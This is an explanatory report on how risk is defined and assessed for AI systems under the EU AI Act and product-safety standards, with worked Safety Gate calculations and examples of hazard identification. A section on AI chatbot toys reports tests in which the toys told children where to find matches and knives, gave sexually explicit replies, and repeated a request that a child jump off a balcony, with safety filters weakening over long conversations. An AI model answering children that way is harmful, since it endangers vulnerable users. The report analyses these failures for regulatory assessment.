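# Risk assessment frameworks for regulating AI systems across sectors

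## What risk means in product safety and in general risk management

Manufacturers and public authorities assess a product's risk by estimating how likely it is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. European product-safety law has relied on such assessments for decades. The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) applies the same idea to AI systems across sectors, from medical devices to recruitment software. It also extends the harms considered beyond injuries to include violations of fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

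The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) uses drain cleaner as an example, which helps explain the basic terms. The cleaner contains sodium hydroxide, a corrosive substance that can severely damage skin and permanently blind a person if drops reach the eye. Its corrosiveness is the hazard, a potential source of harm that exists whether or not anyone opens the bottle. The harm is the burn or the lost eyesight. Severity is how bad the harm is, which can range from a sore fingertip to blindness. Probability is the chance that the harm happens, which depends largely on how people handle the cleaner. Risk is the combination of probability and severity.

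Protective measures such as gloves and protective glasses leave the liquid as corrosive as before but make it much less likely to reach skin or eyes. The risk that remains is the residual risk. It never falls to zero, because someone will eventually pour the liquid without glasses. For this reason, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), the second edition of a document better known as Guide 51, advises standards writers to avoid the word "safe". It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", since readers may take "safety" as a guarantee.

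An assessor needs to consider both parts of the definition, severity and probability. The Commission's guidelines describe a hammer with a weak head and a weak grip. If the head breaks, a splinter can blind the user; a broken grip does less damage but may be far more common. Ranking the two defects by their worst injury alone would be a hazard assessment, and ranking them by frequency alone would ignore how severe an eye injury is. The first mistake has a counterpart in AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that most public risk estimates for advanced AI measure what a model can do, and that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A high score on a test of hacking skill identifies a hazard, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, what they target and what defences they have to get past.

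### Five definitions

Guide 51 comes from the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and many product standards are based on it. Two EU laws also belong to the product safety tradition. The General Product Safety Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) covers consumer products where no more specific EU law does. The AI Act defines risk in *Article 3* (European Commission). Two other documents come from general risk management. ISO 31000, whose current version dates from 2018, is a guideline for organisations of any kind. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

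| Document | Definition of risk | Do gains count? | Risk to whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | No | People, property, the environment |
| General Product Safety Regulation | "probability of an occurrence of a hazard causing harm", combined with the harm's "degree of severity" | No | Health and safety of consumers |
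| AI Act, Article 3(2) | "probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", in combination | No | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| ISO 31000, as Touzet and colleagues give it | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Yes | The organisation's objectives |
| NIST framework | "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences | Yes | Individuals, organisations and society |

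The first three definitions are deliberately worded almost identically. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, presents Article 3(2) as aligned with Guide 51 and with the EU's other product laws. The meaning of harm varies, however. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 includes physical injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The General Product Safety Regulation focuses on consumers' health and safety, although it already directs assessors to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

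The AI Act doesn't define harm. The Commission's slides use the usual product-law reading, "injury or damage", but the Act's purpose under Article 1 is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A formula that safety engineers wrote for burns and crushed fingers therefore has to cover a biased shortlist or a wrongly refused benefit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of risk implies that risk can be calculated, while some legal scholars see a contradiction in putting a measured value on a fundamental right. Gasiola and colleagues think calculating risk can be reconciled with protecting rights, provided the method of calculation suits that purpose.

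ISO 31000 differs from this family by counting gains as well as losses. The "effect" in its definition of risk can be positive, negative or both. Under that definition, a hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans would record both the tumours the system catches earlier and the tumours it misses. Touzet and colleagues report that many experts object to counting such "upside risk". Under Guide 51, only the missed tumours are risk. The earlier diagnoses are considered later, when someone decides how much risk is tolerable. Guide 51 lists benefit to the user among the factors in that decision, along with suitability for purpose, cost effectiveness and the conventions of the society concerned. Separating the two steps prevents a provider from understating a danger by offsetting a benefit against it before anyone decides whether it is tolerable.

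For AI regulation, the more important difference is whose loss counts. In ISO 31000, the objectives at risk are those of the organisation managing the risk. Suppose a bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants wrongly rejects creditworthy people from a small minority. This barely affects the bank's objectives, since it loses only a little business and can insure against the possibility of a lawsuit. Insurance lowers the risk in the bank's own register but does nothing for the rejected applicants. Under Article 3(2), the risk is to the applicants, and only a measure that makes wrongful rejection rarer or less damaging reduces it.

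The NIST framework falls between the two traditions. It defines risk by probability and magnitude, as Guide 51 does, but follows ISO 31000 in allowing consequences to be positive as well as negative. The online guide *Risk management* summarises the framework's purpose as managing risks to individuals, organisations and society. A company that follows it will therefore consider harm to outsiders, though it may list that harm alongside its own commercial risks.

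The ISO 31000 method can also serve interests other than the organisation's own. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions that use AI (EDPS, 2025) applies the method to fairness, accuracy and the rights of the people whose data the institutions process. But the guidance still formally defines risk as the institution's risk of failing to comply with data-protection principles, and it does not rank the likelihood and severity of the risks it describes.

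"Hazard" can be confusing because AI papers use it in two senses. *Uncertainty within AI-related Risk* (2024) divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In its earthquake example, the hazard is the earthquake, including its probability and magnitude; exposure is the people and buildings in the zone; and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. Guide 51 uses similar components but groups them differently. In its 2014 edition, which *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The first definition therefore includes probability in the hazard itself, whereas under Guide 51 sodium hydroxide is a hazard however unlikely it is to cause harm. Anyone reading AI papers from both traditions has to check which sense is meant.

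### Three questions

Beneath most of these definitions lies an older and more explicit scheme. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and each scenario carries its own likelihood and its own consequence. In symbols, risk is a set of triplets:

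R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

where s is a scenario, p its likelihood and x its consequence. For the drain cleaner, one triplet might describe a user who pours too fast, the chance that drops splash into the eye, and permanent blindness. A second might describe a child who finds the bottle.

The scheme adds the scenario, which the two-part definitions leave implicit. An assessor cannot usefully estimate "the probability of discrimination" by a recruitment system without specifying how the discrimination would happen. Suppose the system has learned from past decisions to mark down gaps in employment, so parents returning from leave fall in the ranking, and the recruiter reads only the first fifty names. The assessor can then estimate p by counting how often returning parents rank below fiftieth place, and x is a lost chance at a job through unequal treatment. The Commission's consumer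 guidelines likewise use an "injury scenario" that traces step by step how the hazard reaches the consumer. Touzet and colleagues argue that any sound risk estimate for advanced AI needs scenarios, because numbers alone give no comprehensive picture of the risk. They add that real decisions about trade-offs need numbers as well as scenarios.

### How the definition entered the AI Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 was risk-based but did not define risk. It required providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, to identify known and foreseeable risks. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* pointed out the missing definition in December 2022. The paper used Guide 51's definition and read "harm" as any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights.

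In its negotiating position on the AI Act, Parliament added two definitions to Article 3. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) dates the position to June 2023, and the text is available from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Point 1a defined risk in the words that now stand in Article 3(2). Point 1b defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, together with its ability to affect an individual, several people or a particular group.

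Only the first survived the negotiations. The loss of the second matters because the final Act still lets a provider avoid the strictest rules by arguing that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act names some conditions for this but gives no general criteria. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revised the definition of a safety component and added definitions of company sizes, but left the definition of risk unchanged.

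Parliament's choice affected the technical standards under the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised European standard, companies that follow it are presumed compliant. Many providers will probably prefer that to interpreting the law themselves, so they will work with the standard's idea of risk. ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, already gave organisations guidance on managing AI risk. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), a catalogue entry for the European edition, notes that the standard mirrors the structure of ISO 31000.

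The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, found this a poor fit. Its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, observes that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, while the Act protects individuals. That work also looks at how an organisation is managed, while the Act requires a judgement about a product. In the loan example, the bank could run an exemplary risk process and still sell or use a system that wrongs people. ISO/IEC 23894 also cannot support a presumption of compliance, because it contains only recommendations and sets no requirement that a product could meet or fail.

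The JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) had found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements, and the later brief suggests that European standards could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. But the responsible European committee, JTC 21, declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the newsletter of the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2024). The committee's own draft addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*.

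The new standards took longer to write than the legislature had planned. In October 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues wrote that the full set had not been published by the deadline. The European Union's July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), list the late standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

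### Two jobs for one word

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the AI Act's principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits practices of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and, since the 2026 amendments, AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems, including those for recruitment, lending and diagnosis, may enter the market only if they meet requirements such as testing, transparency and human supervision. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. Gasiola and colleagues leave this level out because legal scholars dispute that it is distinct. Most other systems, including spam filters, pose minimal risk and are subject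 to no obligations. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

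The Act uses one definition of risk both to determine which rules apply to a system and to identify what the provider must reduce. Legal scholars call the first a risk-based approach, meaning that the amount of regulation increases with the amount of risk, and the second risk regulation, meaning that the risk itself is the thing to control. The legislature did most of the work for the first purpose in advance, by judging whole categories of use rather than particular products. For the second purpose, Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess that system, keep the assessment up to date, and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

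Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list. This holds even if one company has tested its product thoroughly on applicants of different ages and backgrounds and another has tested nothing, and the first company's product stays in the class even when the company meets the requirements of Article 9. "High-risk" describes the kind of use, so an authority that reads the label as a finding about either product confuses classification with the assessment of an individual product. The two overlap when a provider claims that a listed system poses no significant risk, because the provider is then assessing an individual product to settle which rules apply. The Commission has not supplied a method of calculation for either task. Gasiola and colleagues looked for one in its documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the 2025 guidelines, and found none.

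## How a product-safety risk assessment is carried out

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities that check whether products on sale are safe. They use a common method to assess how dangerous a product is, and they warn one another about dangerous non-food products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. An authority that acts against a product is legally required to notify the other countries through Safety Gate if the risk is serious, but notification is optional for lower risks.

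The drain cleaner and hammer examples come from the guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018). Since 13 December 2024, authorities have had to follow a binding successor, Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which keeps the procedure and the risk table. The 2018 guidelines are still the better introduction to the method because they include the reasoning behind it and worked examples.

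### From a broken hammer to a risk level

An assessor identifies the product and its hazard, then writes a harm scenario, the chain of events by which the hazard hurts someone. The scenario has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this causes an accident, and the accident causes harm. The assessor starts with the intended user and a foreseeable use. If that doesn't produce the highest risk level, the guidelines suggest trying other users, especially children, and other uses. In the hammer example, someone is knocking a nail into a wall when the hammer's head breaks because its material is too weak. A piece flies into one eye and blinds it.

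The assessor then rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 4, based on how much medical care the person needs and how fully they recover. At this stage, the assessor does not consider whether the injury is acceptable or whether the manufacturer could easily have prevented it.

| Level | Harm to health, as the 2024 regulation describes it | Example from the 2018 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death or danger to life, effects on reproduction or offspring, or more than about 10% disability | Loss of sight in both eyes |
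| 3 | Normally a hospital stay, with effects for more than six months or a permanent loss of function | Loss of sight in one eye |
| 2 | Perhaps a hospital visit, with limited functioning for up to six months | Broken wrist |
| 1 | First aid is enough, and recovery is usually complete | Superficial cut |

The hammer injury is therefore level 3. To find its probability, the assessor estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. A test of the weak material puts the chance that the head breaks during the hammer's lifetime at 1/10. The user's upper body takes up about a tenth of the space into which pieces can fly, so the chance that a piece hits the user is also 1/10. The head makes up about a third of the upper body, and the eyes about a twentieth of the head. Multiplying the four gives the probability of the scenario:

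1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Estimating each step of the scenario separately lets assessors who disagree identify the steps on which they differ. An assessor could also estimate the whole scenario at once, but the guidelines call this a "guesstimate" that might discredit the entire assessment.

The result is the chance that one such hammer blinds its user in one eye. It doesn't depend on how many hammers the manufacturer has sold. A million of them would cause about 170 such injuries, but the authority considers the number on the market only later, when it decides what to do.

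Finally, the assessor reads the risk level off a table, which is the same in both documents.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
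| Over 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A probability of 1/6,000 belongs in the "over 1/10,000" row, so at severity 3 the hammer poses a high risk.

Most products have several scenarios, and a product's overall risk is the highest risk level among them. In the guidelines' example, a folding chair has a 1/500 chance of pinching a finger, which is a low risk at severity 1. It also has a 1/6,000 chance of taking off part of a finger, which is a high risk at severity 3. The chair's overall risk is therefore high.

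Human behaviour can affect the result more than the defect does. Another of the European Commission's examples is a cover that stops small children from pushing metal objects into an electrical socket. When someone pulls out a plug, the cover can come off with it unnoticed. The guidelines put the chance of a fatal shock at 27/160,000, or about 1 in 5,900, which is a serious risk. For a socket that never had a cover, the chance is 3/80,000, or about 1 in 27,000, which is only a high risk. The risk is greater with the cover because the guidelines assume that a child is far more likely to play unattended near a covered socket (1/2) than near a bare one (1/100), presumably since parents who trust the cover watch less closely.

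### Checking the estimate

Since many of these fractions are rough, the 2018 guidelines recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes an estimate and checks whether the risk level changes. Their example is a candle with seeds in it. The seeds catch fire (0.9), nobody is in the room for some time (0.3), furniture or curtains catch fire (0.5), and people elsewhere in the home inhale toxic fumes and die (0.05). Multiplying these gives an overall probability of 0.00675, which is a serious risk at severity 4. If the last estimate is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the overall probability falls to 0.000135, but the risk is still serious. The risk level drops to high only after a further tenfold cut. The guidelines conclude that the assessor can be confident in calling the risk serious.

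The hammer's high rating is less secure, because the risk would be serious if the probability were one band higher and medium if it were one band lower. Every high or medium cell in the table changes level when the probability moves one band in at least one direction, so the check can only confirm results well inside the serious or low areas. When a level changes easily, the guidelines advise rechecking the scenario and, if doubt remains, choosing the higher level.

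### What changed in 2024

The 2024 regulation does not include a sensitivity analysis, though it doesn't prevent authorities from doing one. It also omits the long list of example injuries. It uses the term "harm" where the guidelines used "injury", and its severity table has a second column for other harms, graded by how hard they are to reverse. That column covers interests such as the environment, property and public security, and applies only to products under the EU's product-specific safety laws.

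A scenario may now have no more than five steps, because each extra step can lower the probability considerably. The chair scenario that ends in a lost finger and the socket scenario that ends in a fatal shock both have seven. Merging steps needn't change the result. For example, an assessor could combine the cover coming off (9/10) and nobody noticing (1/10) into a single step of 9/100. But in a long chain, an assessor can easily give too low a probability to events that almost always follow from one another, and each underestimate makes the product look safer than it is.

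The regulation also lists cases in which authorities presume a serious risk and can skip the assessment. These include toys for children under three that contain small parts, and any product that its maker has voluntarily recalled or an online marketplace has voluntarily taken down.

### Medical devices and cars

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, splits the probability of harm in two. P₁ is the probability of a hazardous situation, meaning one that exposes a person to the hazard. P₂ is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. The probability of harm is then:

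P = P₁ × P₂

In the hammer example, the hazardous situation is a user standing in front of the hammer's head when it breaks. P₁ is 1/10, and P₂ is 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20, or 1/600.

Splitting the probability of harm into P₁ and P₂ is useful for AI because the two require different evidence. Suppose that in one of every 500 scans, the software misses a tumour and the radiologist relying on it misses the tumour too (P₁). If the delay worsens the outcome for one in ten of these patients (P₂), the probability of harm is 1/5,000 per scan. A manufacturer could estimate P₁ from trials of radiologists using the software, and P₂ from clinical studies of late diagnosis. The split also shows where a protective measure works, since a second reader lowers P₁ and an early follow-up scan lowers P₂. If the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, which is common with software faults, ISO 14971 requires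 it to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk.

ISO 26262 covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software. It defines risk as Guide 51 does, according to CCAM Taxonomy's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated driving. But its procedure is quite different. The manufacturer imagines a fault occurring in a particular driving situation and gives it three ratings.

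| Rating | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the fault could injure people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous | E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than 10% of operating time) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid it) |

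The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to the strictest level, D. If none of the ratings is zero, the sum of their numbers gives the level: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Faults with a lower sum need only ordinary quality management. Suppose a software fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway. Illustrative ratings of S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability add up to 10, so the braking function has to meet ASIL D. If at least nine in ten drivers could prevent a crash, the controllability rating would be C2 and the requirement ASIL C.

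The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the system to keep the fault rare. A Safety Gate assessor has to estimate how likely a defect is, while ISO 26262 makes a low probability of failure an engineering goal. This suits software, whose failure rate can seldom be estimated reliably before people use it. It helps less when a neural network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle even though no part of the system is faulty. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of danger.

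### A toy that talks

AI toys for young children use generative technology similar to that of chatbots like ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*. A language model composes the answers as the child talks, so the manufacturer can't check each one in advance. The European Commission's guidance for businesses, *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), counts chatbots as products. It also defines health to include mental health, and gives depression, anxiety and poor sleep as examples of harm.

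An authority needs a scenario to assess such a toy with the Safety Gate method. In one possible scenario, a five-year-old asks the toy about matches, the toy explains where people keep them and how to light one, and the child sets fire to their own clothes.

Testers have shown that the toy's part in this scenario is realistic. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items. One of the two, a $120 stuffed panda, also explained how to light a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations continued. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* reports that in the group's 2025 tests, all three toys told researchers where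 to find objects such as matches and knives.

These tests show that the hazard exists, but not how likely an ordinary child is to hear such an answer. The researchers were looking for failures, and children may raise these subjects rarely or often. All the probabilities in the table below are illustrative.

| What the assessor has to fill in | Illustrative value | Evidence or guess? |
|---|---|---|
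| Severity: deep burns over more than 35% of the body | 4 | Evidence: the 2018 list of injuries gives this level |
| Step 1: the child asks the toy about matches | 1/10 | Guess, unless the maker has records of conversations |
| Step 2: the toy explains where to find and how to light them | 1/2 | Partly evidence: tests show it happens, and repeated tests could measure how often |
| Step 3: the child finds matches while no adult is watching | 1/20 | Guess |
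| Step 4: the child lights one and clothing catches fire | 1/10 | Guess, though fire statistics could narrow it |
| Step 5: the burns reach level 4 | 1/5 | Hospital records could supply evidence |

Multiplying the guesses gives a probability of 1/20,000, which at severity 4 is a high risk. Changing only the first guess can change the risk level. If half of all children ask the toy about matches, the probability rises to 1/4,000 and the risk is serious. If only one child in a hundred does, it falls to 1/200,000 and the risk is medium. The toy's risk ranges over three levels because nobody knows how often children talk to their toys about fire, whereas the candle's risk stayed serious even when one estimate became fifty times smaller.

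Splitting the probability in two, as ISO 14971 does, shows more clearly what further testing could achieve. P₁, the chance that the toy gives the dangerous explanation, is 1/10 × 1/2, or 1/20. The manufacturer could replace both fractions with measurements by studying real conversations and repeating the tests. P₂, the chance that the explanation leads to severe burns, is 1/1,000 and depends mostly on what happens in the home. As with the socket cover, parents who believe the toy is safe for small children may leave a child alone with it for longer, which raises the probability in step 3. The sexually explicit answers would need their own scenario, and a severity scale based on hospital treatment fits that harm poorly.

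An authority might never have to do this calculation. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon is removing many of these toys and introducing the kind of screening it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. If Amazon voluntarily removed a toy from sale in the EU, the 2024 regulation would let authorities presume a serious risk, the highest level, without anyone having estimated a probability.

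### What the method presupposes

The Safety Gate method suits hammers and chairs because they are bounded products with known uses, injury data and stable behaviour, and because an assessor can examine their harms one scenario at a time. All five of these conditions are doubtful for a talking toy.

The guidelines tell assessors to identify the product unambiguously, by its brand, model, any production lot number and the company that placed it on the market. Sometimes the company can't be identified. The BBC tested an AI plush toy for children aged three that responded to a question about sex with a self-harm crisis reply, and nobody could find out who makes it (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Even when the maker is known, the language model may run on the servers of another company, which can replace the model while the toy, its box and its serial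 number stay the same. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require manufacturers to keep a product's technical documentation up to date, but a manufacturer can only document changes it knows about.

An assessor can list most of the foreseeable uses of a hammer, but not those of a toy that converses, which people other than the child can also use. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a test in which a toy repeated a tester's request that a child jump off a balcony. The 2018 guidelines allow assessors to include even "totally unperceived" scenarios, because their very low probability keeps them from dominating the result. But if a toy can discuss anything, each particular harmful conversation may be very unlikely even though at least one is quite likely to happen.

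Injury data are scarce for any new product. The guidelines warn against treating an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk, and they recommend discussing new products in a group of perhaps three to five experts. Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) reports that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, and that 52 British MPs and peers want such toys off the market until they are proven safe. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents in which a product causes death or serious effects on health, which may improve the data. But if a toy prompts a child to play with matches and the child is burned, the hospital will probably record an accident with matches, not with a toy.

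A test result is only useful if the product continues to behave as it did in the test. The guidelines allow for slow, predictable changes from ageing. The cords in electric blankets, for example, become fragile after about ten years even if nobody has used the blanket. However, the toys in the PIRG tests changed their behaviour within a single conversation, and a software update could change it again overnight. Although the General Product Safety Regulation requires assessors to consider learning functions, Annex II has no step for a probability that changes over time.

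Finally, assessors don't add risks together. If an angle grinder poses a high risk of electric shock and a high risk of fire, its overall risk is still high, not serious. The guidelines point out that assessors could otherwise raise the level at will by inventing more scenarios. They also argue that it would take many scenarios to reach the next level, since each probability band spans a factor of ten. This is reasonable for a product with one or two defects, but a toy that tells children where to find matches may also tell them where to find knives and plastic bags. If each of these three scenarios had a severity of 4 and the illustrative probability of 1/20,000, the assessor would record three high risks. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 1/6,700, which is serious in the same table.

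## Identifying hazards: intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and unforeseen behaviour

A search for hazards could go on indefinitely, so the AI Act limits what the provider of a high-risk system must look for. Under Article 9(2)(a), the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. Article 9(2)(b) adds the risks that may emerge from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9(3) excludes any risk that the provider couldn't reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for bias in the rankings. It probably needn't consider whether recruiters would lose their jobs if every employer bought such software, because no change to its product would prevent that.

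### Intended purpose and misuse

Providers define the intended purpose of their own systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European risk management standard prEN 18228, repeats the Act's definition almost word for word. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider can't advertise its software for hiring nurses and then assess it only for hiring office staff.

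A provider that describes its system's intended purpose vaguely may have to assess more uses than one that describes it narrowly. Smith (2026), in *AI regulation, standards and reality*, quotes a passage under which the intended purpose of a system whose documents present it as broadly applicable includes high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently excludes them. On this reading, a provider of a general chatbot that doesn't want to look for hazards in recruitment has to rule out that use in the manual, the terms of service and the advertising.

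Misuse means any use outside the intended purpose. According to the notes in the draft standard, it can be intentional or unintentional, and the provider has to consider the behaviour of all relevant types of user. An employer might use the ranking software to decide whom to dismiss. A recruiter with 900 applications might treat the ranking as final, although the manual calls for a human review of each one. That instruction doesn't remove the hazard, because it is foreseeable that busy people will ignore it. The definition also covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If applicants' chatbots learn to write CVs in phrases that the software ranks highly, people who write their own may fall in the ranking, even though nobody has misused anything in the ordinary sense.

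### What "reasonably foreseeable" requires

The legislature added "reasonably" to the Commission's 2021 wording during the negotiations, but the Act doesn't define the word, and lawyers disagree about how thorough a search for hazards it requires.

Jonas Schuett analysed the earlier wording in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Schuett counts a risk as known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen, and the provider could find this out with reasonable effort. An entry in a public incident database is therefore enough, even if the provider hasn't read it. A risk is foreseeable if the harm hasn't happened yet but someone could already identify it. Schuett argues that providers need to know when they may stop looking for risks, but that a provider that causes serious harm shouldn't escape responsibility by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. Schuett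 therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the effort should grow with the potential impact. A provider should find it extremely difficult to plead that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

An economic reading borrows from the law of negligence, where "reasonable" care means precautions that are worth their cost. The provider has to carry out a further search as long as

c < q × H

where c is the cost of the search, q is the chance that it turns up a new hazard, and H is the expected harm that the provider could then prevent. Suppose an audit costs €20,000 and has a 2% chance of revealing a hazard. If removing the hazard would prevent €500,000 of harm, the expected saving is €10,000 and the provider may stop. If it would prevent €5 million, the expected saving is €100,000 and the provider has to pay for the audit. Supporters argue that a stricter rule would waste money and hold back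 useful products, which would conflict with the Act's aim of supporting innovation.

In this formula, effort grows only in proportion to severity. Nobody knows q or H before searching, so a provider that expects to find nothing will calculate that searching isn't worthwhile, and nobody can use the formula to show that the provider is wrong. The formula works better for later rounds of a search, when the results of earlier rounds give some idea of q. It also requires putting a price on a violated right, which many lawyers would refuse to do.

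Other legal scholars use the benchmark of an informed average person doing risk management, which makes the answer depend on what is usual in the trade. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes scaling duties such as data governance and human oversight to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. Applied to the search for hazards, this gives a provider that knows little about a system a reason to look harder, whereas a provider using the economic formula can treat a low guess for q as a reason to stop.

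Under every reading, a provider of recruitment software must at least check the incident databases and compare rankings for men and women, because both steps take little effort and are likely to reveal problems. The disagreement between the readings matters mainly for hazards without a precedent.

### From a characteristic to a harm

The draft standard sets a fixed order for identifying hazards. The provider first describes the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the system's risk-related characteristics, and then works out the hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. The provider estimates risk only after completing these steps. The table applies the sequence to two invented cases.

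| Step | Software for ranking applicants | Software for reading scans |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | It learned from past hiring decisions | It learned from the images of one type of scanner |
| Hazard | It marks down gaps in employment | It overlooks small tumours in images from other scanners |
| Risk scenario | A parent returning from leave applies, ranks below fiftieth place, and the recruiter reads only fifty names | A hospital buys a new scanner, the software clears a scan, and the radiologist accepts the result |
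| Hazardous situation | The parent's chance of an interview depends on the biased ranking | A patient with a tumour depends on the cleared scan |
| Harm | Unequal treatment and a lost chance at a job | Late treatment and a worse outcome |

ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and the probability that the situation leads to harm. Recording the hazardous situation separately shows where each estimate will later have to come from.

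CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft on logging, reproduces the definitions behind these steps. It uses Guide 51's definition of a hazard, but a note narrows this for security problems, so that a weakness in the software is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm. A flaw that exposes applicants' files would qualify, but one that only lets a competitor copy the model would not. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected is aware of it. The provider therefore has to count the harm to the parent in the table even if the parent never learns why no invitation came.

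The definition of harm has changed during drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) quotes an earlier version that counted damage to property or the environment as harm in its own right. In the May 2026 version, such damage counts only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so the assessor has to trace how it could affect a person. The text may change again. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 11 November 2026 as the end of the comment period.

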